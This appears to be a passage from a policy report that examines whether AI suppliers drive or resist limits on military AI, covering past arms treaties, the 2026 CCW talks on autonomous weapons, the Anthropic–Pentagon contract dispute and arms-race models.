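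Their theory does not easily explain the failure at Geneva in 1927, though. Cruisers were not much harder to count than battleships, and the same countries limited them three years later without inspectors. The talks failed because the negotiators disagreed about the number and size of cruisers each navy should have. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, notes that discussions of arms control focus heavily on technical problems like verification, and examines why rivals negotiate in the first place. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank that favors strong nuclear forces, argues that hostile states will not give up weapons they consider critical to their goals. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, is less pessimistic, arguing that the superpowers used arms control to prevent war and protect their joint dominance.

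Suppliers can also ease the conflict between verification and security, making a treaty easier to reach, by letting inspectors practice in their factories. They can worsen it by treating every production method as a secret. Military AI resembles the aircraft of the 1920s because civilian and military versions look alike, and an inspector who could tell them apart might learn a great deal else. The talks on autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) could therefore fail even if every supplier wanted a ban.

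### Weapons that armed forces could do without

President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. The weapons were slow and unpredictable, and the United States could deter an attack with nuclear weapons. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird supported the decision, although the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep some of the program. The government had made the weapons in its own plants, so few companies stood to lose business. Part of the Army's main biological laboratory became a cancer research center.

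The convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program after signing. It is hard for Coe and Vaynman to explain, because neither side could reliably detect cheating. The most likely explanation is that American leaders valued the weapons so little that they could tolerate the risk of Soviet cheating.

The 1997 ban on antipersonnel landmines also passed without strict inspections. Mines are cheap and made up a tiny part of most suppliers' sales. When Human Rights Watch asked American companies that year to stop making parts for mines, 17, including Motorola, agreed, though some larger suppliers refused. The United States still did not sign, mainly because its military wanted mines to defend South Korea. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, decided to leave the treaty because they feared an invasion. Their decision is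 good evidence for the realists' view that states arm because of threats.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The ratings in this table are rough judgments. "Military attachment" means how much the American armed forces wanted to keep the weapon or activity.

| Limit | What suppliers stood to lose | Military attachment | Could rivals check? | Compensation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
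| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | A lot; ships under construction | Strong | Yes, from outside | Carriers and cruisers | Agreed |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Some; chemical controls | Strong in one service | Use only | None | US stayed out until 1975 |
| Geneva naval conference, 1927 | A lot; cruisers on order | Strong | Mostly, from outside | None | Failed |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Little; tests moved underground | Strong | Yes, from outside | Safeguards | Agreed |
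| MIRV ban, 1970 | A lot; entering service | Strong | Poorly after testing | None | Failed |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Little; government production | Weak | No | Civilian research | Agreed |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Some; missiles in service | Moderate | With inspectors | Other missiles stayed legal | Agreed |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Almost nothing | Weak | With inspectors | Exports and destruction work | Agreed |
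| Complete test ban, 1996 | Laboratory work | Moderate | Disputed for small tests | New laboratory program | Senate refused |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | Little | Strong | Poorly | None | Agreed without US |
| New START, 2010 | Some; future orders | Strong | With inspectors | Modernization | Agreed |

Each limit the United States accepted either covered weapons its military hardly wanted or left suppliers and officers with other work. Such compensation was not always enough to get a limit accepted, as the rejection of the comprehensive test ban shows. The United States did sometimes give up weapons already in service, scrapping working battleships in 1922 and working missiles after 1987. But a limit on an existing weapon usually needed a strong push from political leaders or a substitute the military could accept.

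Eleven cases are too few to separate the effects of five or six causes, especially when the causes tend to occur together. Biological weapons, for example, had few private suppliers and a military that barely wanted them, so nobody can tell from that case which mattered more. The ratings could also be biased, because a military's attachment to a weapon is easier to rate as weak once the military has given it up.

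Different cases could also lead to a different conclusion. All eleven reached a negotiation or a formal agreement, so the list leaves out any limit that officials never proposed because they expected the industry to defeat it. If companies had their greatest influence at that early stage, the table understates their influence. The evidence is also mostly American, and even in the United States much lobbying leaves few records. Historians know a good deal about what the shipbuilders paid for in Geneva largely because Shearer sued them for more money.

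## Are AI suppliers resisting limits on military AI?

No public evidence shows that AI suppliers have helped block international limits on autonomous weapons. Governments have blocked them themselves. In the main dispute of 2026, a supplier wanted to keep two limits that the Pentagon wanted to remove. The Pentagon then turned to other suppliers, so its choice of firms may matter more than what those firms say about arms control.

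### The November 2026 conference

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. In November 2026 they met in Geneva for a review conference, where they had to decide whether to start negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons.

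About 100 countries supported binding rules on AI weapons, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots puts the worldwide total at 130, with about a dozen opposed, as Edwards reported for Newsweek in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed finishing a draft in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee suggested 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

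The proposal shrank over the week. The table is based on Løvold's (2026) account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" in brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates understood |
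| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate" an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's delegates blocked the agenda on the first day and later would not accept the word "negotiate". Their leader reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized any negotiations. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but Reuters also reports that Russia's opposition weakened the result. According to Jurist, a legal news site, Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty.

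Under the final mandate, a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting the instrument. Once the draft is ready, the parties will decide by consensus whether the instrument will be legally binding and whether it will prohibit anything, so Russia and the United States can each use a veto again. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the agreement a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). It at least commits Russia and the United States to two more years of work on a text.

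Supporters of a treaty have other routes. Article 8 of the convention lets a majority of its parties call a conference on a new protocol. By August, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). That is one more than the 65 needed for a majority of the 128 parties, though some of the 66 might not want to bypass Russia. States could also negotiate a separate treaty outside the convention, as they did for landmines. Either way, the result would bind only the countries that joined it.

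The expert group's report had already lost much of its content in September. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports a Washington Post finding that the United States and Russia had forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same investigation, adds that the final text no longer required autonomous systems to work predictably and reliably. The two delegations proposed changes for about 15 hours in a closed session. Each had about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as other delegations, and smaller delegations could not keep up.

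### An American position older than the contracts

The US position on autonomous weapons predates the Pentagon's contracts with AI laboratories by more than a decade. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, five years before Project Maven began. The directive says that autonomous weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The word "appropriate" gives commanders a lot of room. A ship's defenses against incoming drones may need little human input in the moment, while an attack drone circling over a city may need much more. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes how American diplomats have defended this standard since the formal expert talks began in 2017. They make the same arguments each time:

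- The laws of war already require human judgment where it matters most.
- A fixed standard of control would put American forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignored it.
- Commanders and operators remain responsible for what their weapons do.

In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, which was new wording for a position it already held.

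The policy is older than OpenAI and Anthropic, so neither company can have caused it. Older contractors could have had some influence on it, because they were already selling the Pentagon weapons that can fire without an order for each target, such as the Phalanx gun that protects ships from missiles. But the Navy had its own reason to keep the Phalanx legal, since a sailor may be too slow to stop a missile. Newer suppliers might also have kept the policy from becoming stricter, but that would be very hard to detect.

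Better evidence of whether suppliers are resisting limits may come soon, when the Pentagon updates its rules on autonomous weapons. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the update within 90 days, but by late September the Pentagon had not published a new version. If the new version drops a safeguard, such as the requirement for realistic testing, researchers could ask which companies had requested the change.

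### What companies have said and done

No known lobbying filing, congressional testimony or company statement shows an American AI supplier working against the Geneva talks. Press accounts of the conference describe objections from governments, not companies. Campaigners had good reason to publicize any corporate lobbying they knew about, so their silence is some evidence that there was none.

This is weak evidence, though. US lobbying reports list the subject and the agencies a firm contacted, but they do not have to include what the firm asked for. The final bargaining took place in private. A company could also influence American policy through advisers or informal conversations that leave no public record.

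AI suppliers' documented lobbying on defense is mostly for easier buying rules. Some of their leaders have disagreed publicly about autonomous weapons. Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, has argued that refusing to build smarter weapons is not the moral choice if the alternative is a landmine that cannot tell a school bus from a tank. Brandon Tseng, a cofounder of the drone maker Shield AI, said in 2024 that nobody in the United States wanted fully autonomous weapons. Luckey's public argument against a ban does not show that he is working to defeat one.

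Some people in the industry once asked for limits. In 2017 the founders of 116 robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter urging the CCW's parties to protect the world from autonomous weapons. Nine years later Musk's xAI was bidding in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software. The prospect of contracts may have changed Musk's mind, but so may the war in Ukraine, where both armies came to rely on drones. Musk had signed the letter even though SpaceX, another of his companies, already had Pentagon contracts and was launching military satellites.

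Lobbying by American suppliers cannot explain Russia's veto. Russia's largest arms makers are state-owned, and American firms' lobbyists have no influence in Moscow. Because the CCW works by consensus, Russia's refusal would have blocked a negotiating mandate even if every American company had campaigned for one. American suppliers could still influence whether the United States joins a treaty negotiated elsewhere or sets stricter rules for its own forces.

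### Anthropic's two limits

Contracts can also limit military AI. Anthropic did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into the Pentagon's AI contracts within 180 days. These terms let the military use a model for any lawful purpose, even if the supplier's own policy forbids it.

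Relations got worse after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in an operation that used Claude. A senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir whether Claude had been involved, in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied this and said it had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon.

The Pentagon's main objection was that Anthropic's limits were unclear in some cases. If Claude sorts a list of possible targets and an officer approves all of them in a minute, for example, people could disagree about whether the weapon is fully autonomous. Officials said they could not negotiate with a company over each such case, or risk a model refusing a task during an operation. They also argued that elected leaders and military commanders should make these decisions, rather than Silicon Valley executives. They said the Pentagon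 had no plans to do either of the things Anthropic feared.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a public statement that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human supervision. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology, because the government may legally buy scattered data about a person and AI can combine it into a detailed picture of their life. Amodei did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle or seek the ban that campaigners want, and wrote that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense.

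The limits also raised a verification problem, much like the one that has stopped arms treaties. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* quotes one source who doubted that Anthropic could see enough of the Pentagon's operations to know how officers used Claude, and another who said that it could. If the skeptic was right, the limits depended largely on the Pentagon's good faith.

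### The supply-chain designation in court

Hegseth used the supply-chain designation, which also kept Claude out of contractors' Pentagon work. The Pentagon could have let the contract lapse instead. The government more often uses this label for companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026).

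Anthropic challenged its supply chain risk designations in two courts. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes both rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

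The Washington majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to act after Anthropic refused to allow the two uses, and it rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Federal Times. That is a serious worry about a model that officers use in combat, but a weaker reason to keep the model out of a contractor's other Pentagon work, such as drafting documents, where a refusal would rarely endanger anyone.

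On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It could have earned at most $200 million from its Pentagon contract. The government can thus put strong pressure on even a supplier that hardly depends on military sales.

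### What the other laboratories accepted

OpenAI published some of the terms of its agreement for classified work. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI soon added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans. It also runs the models in the cloud instead of on the weapons and keeps control of its safety filters.

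The weapons clause forbids little beyond what the Pentagon's own policy already forbids. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment but not human approval of every strike, so an autonomous drone that met the directive's standard could also satisfy the contract. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive. OpenAI says its agreement refers to the policy as it stood at signing, which would protect the company from later changes, but critics doubt that the published wording does this.

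Google has not published its contract. Press reports from April 2026 say it allows any lawful government purpose. They also describe a statement that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but say Google cannot veto lawful military decisions. If the reports are accurate, the statement mainly records what the two sides expect.

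| Company | Terms on autonomous weapons | Who decides whether a use is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No fully autonomous weapons | Anthropic's usage policy |
| OpenAI | No independent control where law or policy requires a human | Law and Pentagon policy, with OpenAI's filters as a check |
| Google | Reportedly not intended for use without appropriate human oversight | Reportedly the government, within the law |
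| xAI | Reportedly "all lawful use" | The government, within the law |

OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons, yet the Pentagon signed with OpenAI and blacklisted Anthropic. The companies' limits sound similar, but the published terms differ mainly in who decides what is allowed. The Pentagon could more easily accept a limit that repeated its own policy than one that a company could interpret for itself.

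In February 2025, five months before its contract for AI models, Google dropped a promise not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It had made that promise after the 2018 protests over Project Maven. When it dropped the promise, two of its senior executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Google may have changed the policy to win such work, but it had been selling cloud computing to the military since 2022, so the timing does not establish whether it made the change to win a contract or for other reasons.

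### Choosing suppliers that agree

Anthropic's refusal counts against the claim that military contracts make firms favor unrestricted use. The company had a major contract and a head start on classified networks, and it still wanted limits. But its refusal is a weak test of whether a firm that depends on the military would also insist on limits. A company as dependent as Anduril would be a much better test, and no such company is known to have refused a similar demand.

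The Pentagon could find other suppliers, so it did not need to change Anthropic's mind. Suppose each potential supplier independently has a 60 percent chance of refusing a certain use. With one supplier, the Pentagon has a 60 percent chance of being turned down, but with five, the chance that all of them refuse is only about 8 percent. The Pentagon would therefore probably find a willing supplier even if most of the industry disliked the use.

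Competition among suppliers, the usual protection against supplier lock-in, therefore makes it harder for any one company to impose a limit. Real firms also watch one another, so if the Pentagon punishes the first to refuse, the others may become less willing to refuse, making it even less likely that all of them will. An official told Axios that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three laboratories.

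xAI fits this account best. It reportedly accepted "all lawful use" at every classification level while other suppliers were still bargaining. Project Maven is an older example, in which the Pentagon found willing replacements for Google without having to punish it.

OpenAI fits less well. Sources told Axios that OpenAI and Google executives shared some of Anthropic's worries. In the drone software contest, OpenAI had offered to turn voice commands into digital instructions but not to control drones or select targets. Despite its objections, OpenAI accepted the government's own rules as the limit in its agreement with the Pentagon, and the threat to Anthropic may have helped bring about that agreement.

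Politics may also have influenced the Pentagon's choice as much as the terms did. Officials called Anthropic the most "ideological" of the AI labs, and the California court found that the government had punished it for its speech. If politics mattered that much, a company with better political connections might have kept the same limits. The Pentagon had not always insisted on unrestricted use, since it accepted Anthropic's contract in 2025, when the company already had a usage policy. The Pentagon's demands changed within months, while Anthropic's limits stayed much the same.

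The Pentagon demanded fewer limits, and one supplier fought it in court. That order of events is hard to reconcile with the idea that suppliers drove the change, because they would then have asked for fewer limits themselves and the Pentagon would have agreed. Hegseth wanted to adopt AI faster than China could, which fits the realist view that governments arm because they fear rivals. Some suppliers may have encouraged that fear in private, but the public record of this dispute does not show it.

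The Pentagon's choice of suppliers could still create a constituency against limits later. Companies that accept its terms will gain staff with security clearances and experience of military operations. When Congress or a future president considers a limit on autonomous weapons, officials will ask those companies whether it would work. Anthropic could still give its opinion, but it would have no recent classified work to draw on, and a rival could call its advice outdated.

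If the full appeals court overturns the designation on rehearing, the Pentagon could still buy models elsewhere, but it would find it harder to threaten the rest of a company's business. A laboratory with little military revenue could then refuse to allow a particular use of its models and lose little more than the contract.

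## Does lock-in speed up deployment, or does rivalry explain it?

Fear of China, lessons from Ukraine and the pace of commercial AI could explain most of the Pentagon's recent rush to deploy AI, even without lock-in. Suppliers asked for many of the same changes that officials wanted, so the suppliers' influence is hard to isolate. Lock-in probably matters more later, because it could keep spending and deployment high after the original reasons for them have weakened.

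### Two explanations of arms races

Action-reaction theories hold that each state arms because its rival does. The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson put this idea into equations in the 1930s. In his model, a state's military spending rises with its rival's spending and its own grievances, and falls as the burden of paying for weapons grows. Domestic theories hold instead that officers, laboratories and companies push for weapons their country would not otherwise buy.

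Lock-in and rivalry can both speed up deployment in the same arms race. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Innovation and the Arms Race*, studied how the United States and the Soviet Union decided to develop nuclear weapons. American innovations came "from the bottom", at the initiative of researchers and military officials, while Soviet ones came "from the top", in response to foreign developments. *How technology fuels the arms race*, an article in Technology Review, adds that the Soviet system could then concentrate its resources and mass-produce weapons. If this is right, an American laboratory that won money for an unnecessary weapon could have prompted a sensible Soviet buildup in response.

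Charles Glaser, in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, asks whether building up arms is a state's best way to protect itself. If it is, the buildup is justified even if suppliers lobbied for it. To show that a military AI program is a mistake, a critic therefore has to show that the country had a better option, not just that suppliers lobbied for the program.

### What lock-in does in a simple model

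Suppose each of two states spends a basic amount, *a*, plus half of what its rival spends. The basic amount covers every motive, such as a territorial dispute, except the rival's current spending.

spending = *a* + 0.5 × rival's spending

If *a* is 10 for both, they settle at 20 each, because 10 plus half of 20 is 20. If tension eases and *a* falls to 5, they settle at 10 each.

If one state is locked in and stays at 20, its rival will spend 15 (5 plus half of 20), even though the rival is free to cut and has less to quarrel about. If the locked-in state can cut its spending by 10 percent a year, it will take about seven years to return to 10.

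| Years after tension eases | Locked-in state | Rival | Each state without lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| 1 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| 3 | 14.6 | 12.3 | 10 |
| 5 | 11.8 | 10.9 | 10 |
| 7 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Over that period, the locked-in state spends about 34 more than it would have without lock-in, and its rival spends about 17 more. The rival, which has no lock-in, therefore bears a third of the waste.

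In this example, lock-in delays the end of the race but doesn't start it. Lobbying by suppliers could also raise spending from the beginning. If it added 1 to one state's basic amount, that state's spending would rise by 1.33 and its rival's by 0.67.

Real states may react to their rivals more strongly than the model assumes. Collier and Hoeffler, in *Military expenditure*, used global data for 1960 to 1999 and estimated that an initial increase by one country eventually raises spending both there and in its neighbor by more than twice the initial amount. The model would match that result if each state added about 80 percent of its rival's spending instead of half. Both would then spend 50 in tense times and 25 in calm ones, and a state locked in at 50 would hold its rival at 45. But the estimate covers the total military budgets of neighboring countries, so it may be a poor guide to AI spending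 by two powers separated by an ocean.

The model also treats spending as equivalent to military strength. A state that keeps buying an obsolete weapon should worry its rival less than one that is free to buy the best, so some lock-in might reassure the rival. Secrecy could have the opposite effect, since a rival that cannot see what a classified AI program does may assume the worst. If China does not react to Pentagon contracts, American lock-in wastes American money but does not increase Chinese spending.

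### How a race can make AI less safe

Richardson's approach leaves out safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, includes it in a model of teams competing to build a very powerful AI. Each team can put effort into safety, which slows it down. The fastest team wins, and the less effort it put into safety, the greater the chance of a disaster that ruins everyone.

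Much depends on how badly each team wants to stop the others from winning. Suppose there are two teams, full safety costs 1 unit of progress, and the leader is 0.2 ahead. Each team values a safe victory by its rival half as much as its own. The leader can then choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. To overtake, the other team would have to cut its safety level to 0.2, which would give it a 20 percent chance of a safe victory. If it lets the leader win, there is a 40 percent chance of a safe victory that it values half as much, so overtaking brings no gain.

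If each team thinks the other's victory is as bad as a disaster, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. Less obviously, the danger in the model can also grow when teams know more about each other's progress.

Most military AI differs from this in ways that favor caution. A faulty targeting tool may kill civilians or the army's own soldiers, but it does not destroy both countries, and the military that deploys it suffers many of the consequences. Deploying a tool six months after a rival is also rarely as bad as losing a war.

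Even so, officials who believe that coming second would be catastrophic will accept more risk than those who don't. Suppliers can strengthen that belief when they promote their products, whether or not they share it.

### The November 2025 overhaul

On November 7, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a broad change in how the Pentagon buys weapons. According to Rev's transcript, *Hegseth at National War College*, he wanted to take more risk in buying so that troops would face less in battle. He preferred an "85% solution" today to a perfect one that never arrives. He thought work that used to take three to eight years could happen within one year.

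Hegseth's main reason for the reforms was that adversaries were "moving fast". CSIS's *What to Expect from Secretary Hegseth's November 7 Speech* likewise attributes them to the threat from China and to weaknesses in American industry. The war in Ukraine was another reason. PBS quotes a July memo in which Hegseth called drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation" and lifted some restrictions on buying them. The Army hopes to buy a million small drones in two to three years, according to Defense One (2025). That would be roughly seven to ten times its current rate, but about a tenth of what Ukraine and Russia each produce.

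Hegseth, however, described the Pentagon's own bureaucracy at greater length than any other adversary. He then revealed that he had taken the passage almost word for word from a speech Donald Rumsfeld gave on September 10, 2001. The complaint is older than any of today's AI suppliers, and Rumsfeld made it when China was a much weaker military rival. Rivalry and lobbying therefore cannot explain where the idea for the reform came from, though they may explain why it got further this time.

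Suppliers had asked for something similar. In October 2024 Palantir's Shyam Sankar published a long reform proposal, and three months later he attached it to his statement for a Senate hearing (Sankar (2025), in *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee*). Several of his requests closely match what Hegseth announced.

| Sankar's proposal | Hegseth's overhaul |
|---|---|
| Stop treating formal requirements as the goal | Central validation ends, and bids may miss some requirements |
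| Move money within two months instead of two years | Portfolio executives may shift money within authorized limits |
| Stop rotating officers every two or three years | Key leaders serve at least four years |
| Put more competitive pressure on defense firms | Programs keep at least two qualified sources through initial production |

Sankar, who attended the speech, called it a "rallying cry" (*War Footing*). Responsible Statecraft notes that President Trump's executive orders also matched some of Silicon Valley's longtime goals, including commercial products, fewer rules and speed over testing.

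This overlap suggests shared aims, but it is weak evidence that Palantir caused the reform. Sankar's testimony praised a report and a bill by Senator Roger Wicker, the committee's chairman. Hegseth said that many of his changes came directly from work with Congress on that bill and a similar one in the House. Sankar also based his case on Taiwan and Ukraine. Senators would have had much less reason to listen to him without those threats, so the rivalry probably made the lobbying more effective.

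Parts of the overhaul would hurt suppliers. Hegseth told the largest contractors to invest their own money and speed up or "fade away", and he wanted other firms to be able to replace parts of a system without the main contractor's help. Newer companies gain at first, but the rule will eventually apply to them too if officials enforce it.

Preferring commercial products may also be a less effective way to speed up deployment than it was in 2025. Green (2026), in *The Make-or-Buy Line has Moved*, describes using AI agents in an Army pilot program to build a searchable database of procurement law. It took two weekends and cost about $1,700, compared with $840,000 or more for a contractor's version, as estimated by a standard method. Green concludes that the Pentagon could buy AI models and computing power but write nearly all its other software itself. One prototype by an enthusiast does not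 prove that, but if such results are common and the Pentagon keeps buying finished software anyway, speed will no longer be a good explanation for those purchases.

Lock-in is more clearly a possible result of the overhaul than a cause of it. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* promises companies "bigger, longer deals" to get them to invest in new factories, and mentions guaranteed orders and protected funding. These commitments would help the United States replace missiles in a long war, but they would also make it more expensive to stop buying if relations with China improved.

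### The "AI-first" strategy

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force. In his memorandum (Department of War, 2026), he calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" and lists testing among the possible "blockers" that officials should remove. A new board can waive any requirement not set by law. Hegseth also argues that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", which could refer to AI that does not behave as intended or to offices that disagree with one another. Under either reading, his argument is close to the reasoning in *Racing to the Precipice*.

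The order also asserts that the United States is ahead of its adversaries. In that model, a bigger lead allows more safety, so a country that believed it was ahead should be able to do more testing. Officials may be less confident than this claim suggests. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026) cites a New York Times report that autonomous drones in a Chinese military parade had alarmed the Pentagon, which concluded that it was behind.

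The memorandum attributes the race to the accelerating pace of American commercial AI and does not name China or any other rival. It requires suppliers to make their newest models available to the military within 30 days of public release. If a company released a major model every two months, the Pentagon would have to install six a year from that company alone, so commercial release schedules would set the pace of military deployment whatever China did.

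There is no public evidence that a supplier wrote or requested the 30-day rule, though it favors companies that release models often. Annett and Giordano mention in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Hegseth announced the strategy at SpaceX. The venue suggests a close relationship, but it is weak evidence of who shaped the policy.

Two other rules could create program lock-in without any lobbying. Under the first, officials will review the funding of military exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI. Under the second, they will rely mainly on figures about AI tools' use and effect to decide which tools to keep funding. A commander who sees no need for AI in an exercise therefore has a financial reason to include it anyway, and the resulting figures would help justify more funding. By May 2026, more than 1.3 million people had used the Pentagon's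 chatbot portal, which is good evidence that staff have adopted it but not that it has improved their work.

### Cuts to testing and civilian protection

Hegseth also halved the staff of the office that oversees tests of major weapons and ended its contractor support, according to Toh and Ayoub. The office was responsible for 268 systems, some of which rely heavily on AI.

Officials argue that the Pentagon had too many people supervising tests and too few carrying them out. The acquisition strategy includes plans for better test ranges, more simulation and more testers. It also returns oversight of most programs to the armed services, which could remove some duplication. But a service that wants a weapon is not an independent judge of it, and cutting supervisors saves little time if a program is waiting for a test range.

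Recent failures show why independent tests matter. In one exercise off California, the Navy struggled to control drone boats running Anduril's software and halted work for a safety review. Anduril later said it had fixed the problem. By 2023 the Army had spent about $1.5 billion on its augmented-reality headset, and a congressman said most soldiers who tried it had reported at least one physical impairment. A year earlier, auditors had found that officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would accept the headset.

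Gledhill writes in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* that a 2025 defense bill to roll back testing and pricing rules had broad support from the defense industry, and that technology companies also wanted faster buying. This is evidence of general pressure, but not evidence that companies asked for this particular office to be halved. Suppliers' interests also differ, because a company with an unfinished product gains from weak tests, while a company with a good one may want proof that it works. After its drones crashed in tests, Anduril said it was important to find faults before a product reached the field.

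Some of the loosening came earlier. The Pentagon's 2012 rules on autonomous weapons required tests to "ensure" that systems were robust enough to minimize failures. The 2023 version, issued under President Biden, required only that tests "provide sufficient confidence". The AI laboratories received their large Pentagon contracts two years later.

Hegseth has also cut back the Pentagon's work to reduce civilian harm, and neither rivalry nor lock-in explains this well. The cutback would do little to increase AI companies' sales, and China's progress in drones does not obviously require it. Hegseth's own beliefs are a more likely cause, since he had criticized restrictive rules of engagement for years.

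### Does China have similar interests?

China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to remove barriers between civilian technology and weapons production. Phenomenal World describes how the policy ties private and even foreign investment to a national arms industry protected by export controls. Its example is AVIC, the main producer of China's military aircraft, which is designing a new generation of fighters in competition with the United States.

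Chinese arms makers may depend less on military orders than American ones do. Using Defense News's list of the largest arms companies, Sankar calculated that in 2023 defense made up an average of 73.4 percent of revenue at the American firms and 27.2 percent at the Chinese ones. He wanted American contractors to win more civilian customers. Judging by these figures, a Chinese firm may be able to survive a canceled weapon more easily than an American one.

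Some people would still have reason to resist. Managers of state-owned companies want large budgets, officers want new equipment, and local officials want to keep factories open. They cannot finance an election campaign against a skeptical politician, but they can argue for a program inside the party and the army. Such arguments leave few public records, so their influence is much harder to study than that of American lobbying.

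If China's system works like the Soviet one that Evangelista described, its leaders mainly respond to what the United States does, and American lock-in would matter a lot. But China has strong private technology companies, which the Soviet Union lacked, so new military ideas could well come from those companies rather than from the leadership. Chinese leaders can also react to many things besides American contracts, including public AI models, export controls on chips and American strikes on Iran. A response to any of these would be evidence of rivalry, but not of a race driven by procurement.

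### Older weapons as a brake

Lock-in may currently be slowing the deployment of military AI, because commitments to older weapons use up most of the money. In *Keeping Score on Procurement Reform* (2026), Madeline Hart estimates that only about 20 percent of the Pentagon's contract dollars are available for new purchases in any year. Hart works for Palantir, which would gain if more of that money were available.

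In fiscal year 2025 the Pentagon spent $490 billion on contracts, of which $93 billion, or 19 percent, went to commercial products. The commercial share has barely changed since 2012. To raise that share to 24 percent in one year, officials would have to shift another $24.6 billion of the roughly $100 billion for new purchases to commercial products, increasing their share of new spending from 38.5 percent to 63 percent.

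Officials rarely force a switch to commercial products. A 2025 executive order required agencies to seek approval for noncommercial purchases, and reviewers rejected fewer than 1 percent of the requests.

Hart's figures have limits. Federal data do not label new purchases, so Hart searched contract descriptions for words such as "renewal" and "sustainment". Fiscal year 2025 ended before Hegseth announced his overhaul, so the figures cannot show whether it is working. They may also miss AI that enters the forces through old contracts, as an upgrade to an existing aircraft or an extra order for software.

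Lock-in may not slow AI deployment for long, because AI programs will become established too. Once the Pentagon has used a system for a few years, its renewals will be part of the protected 80 percent and could block newer programs.

### Competition without military orders

AI companies would keep racing one another even if the Pentagon canceled every contract. Green puts new venture funding for AI at $178 billion in the first quarter of 2026. That is about 30 times the $5.8 billion the Pentagon earmarked for nine notable AI firms in a full year.

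Phenomenal World argues instead that technology companies have turned to the military partly because profits from AI are disappointing. Government money could tempt a company that is short of customers, but this explanation is less convincing for OpenAI or Google, whose known military contracts are small compared with their other income.

Without military procurement, civilian demand would still drive improvements in foundation models, but armies would put them to use more slowly. Someone has to pay for the drones, secure networks and connections to military sensors needed to turn a model into a finished weapon. Military orders therefore influence deployment much more than the underlying technology, so any effect of lock-in on the AI race should appear mainly in deployment.

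### How to separate cause from accompaniment

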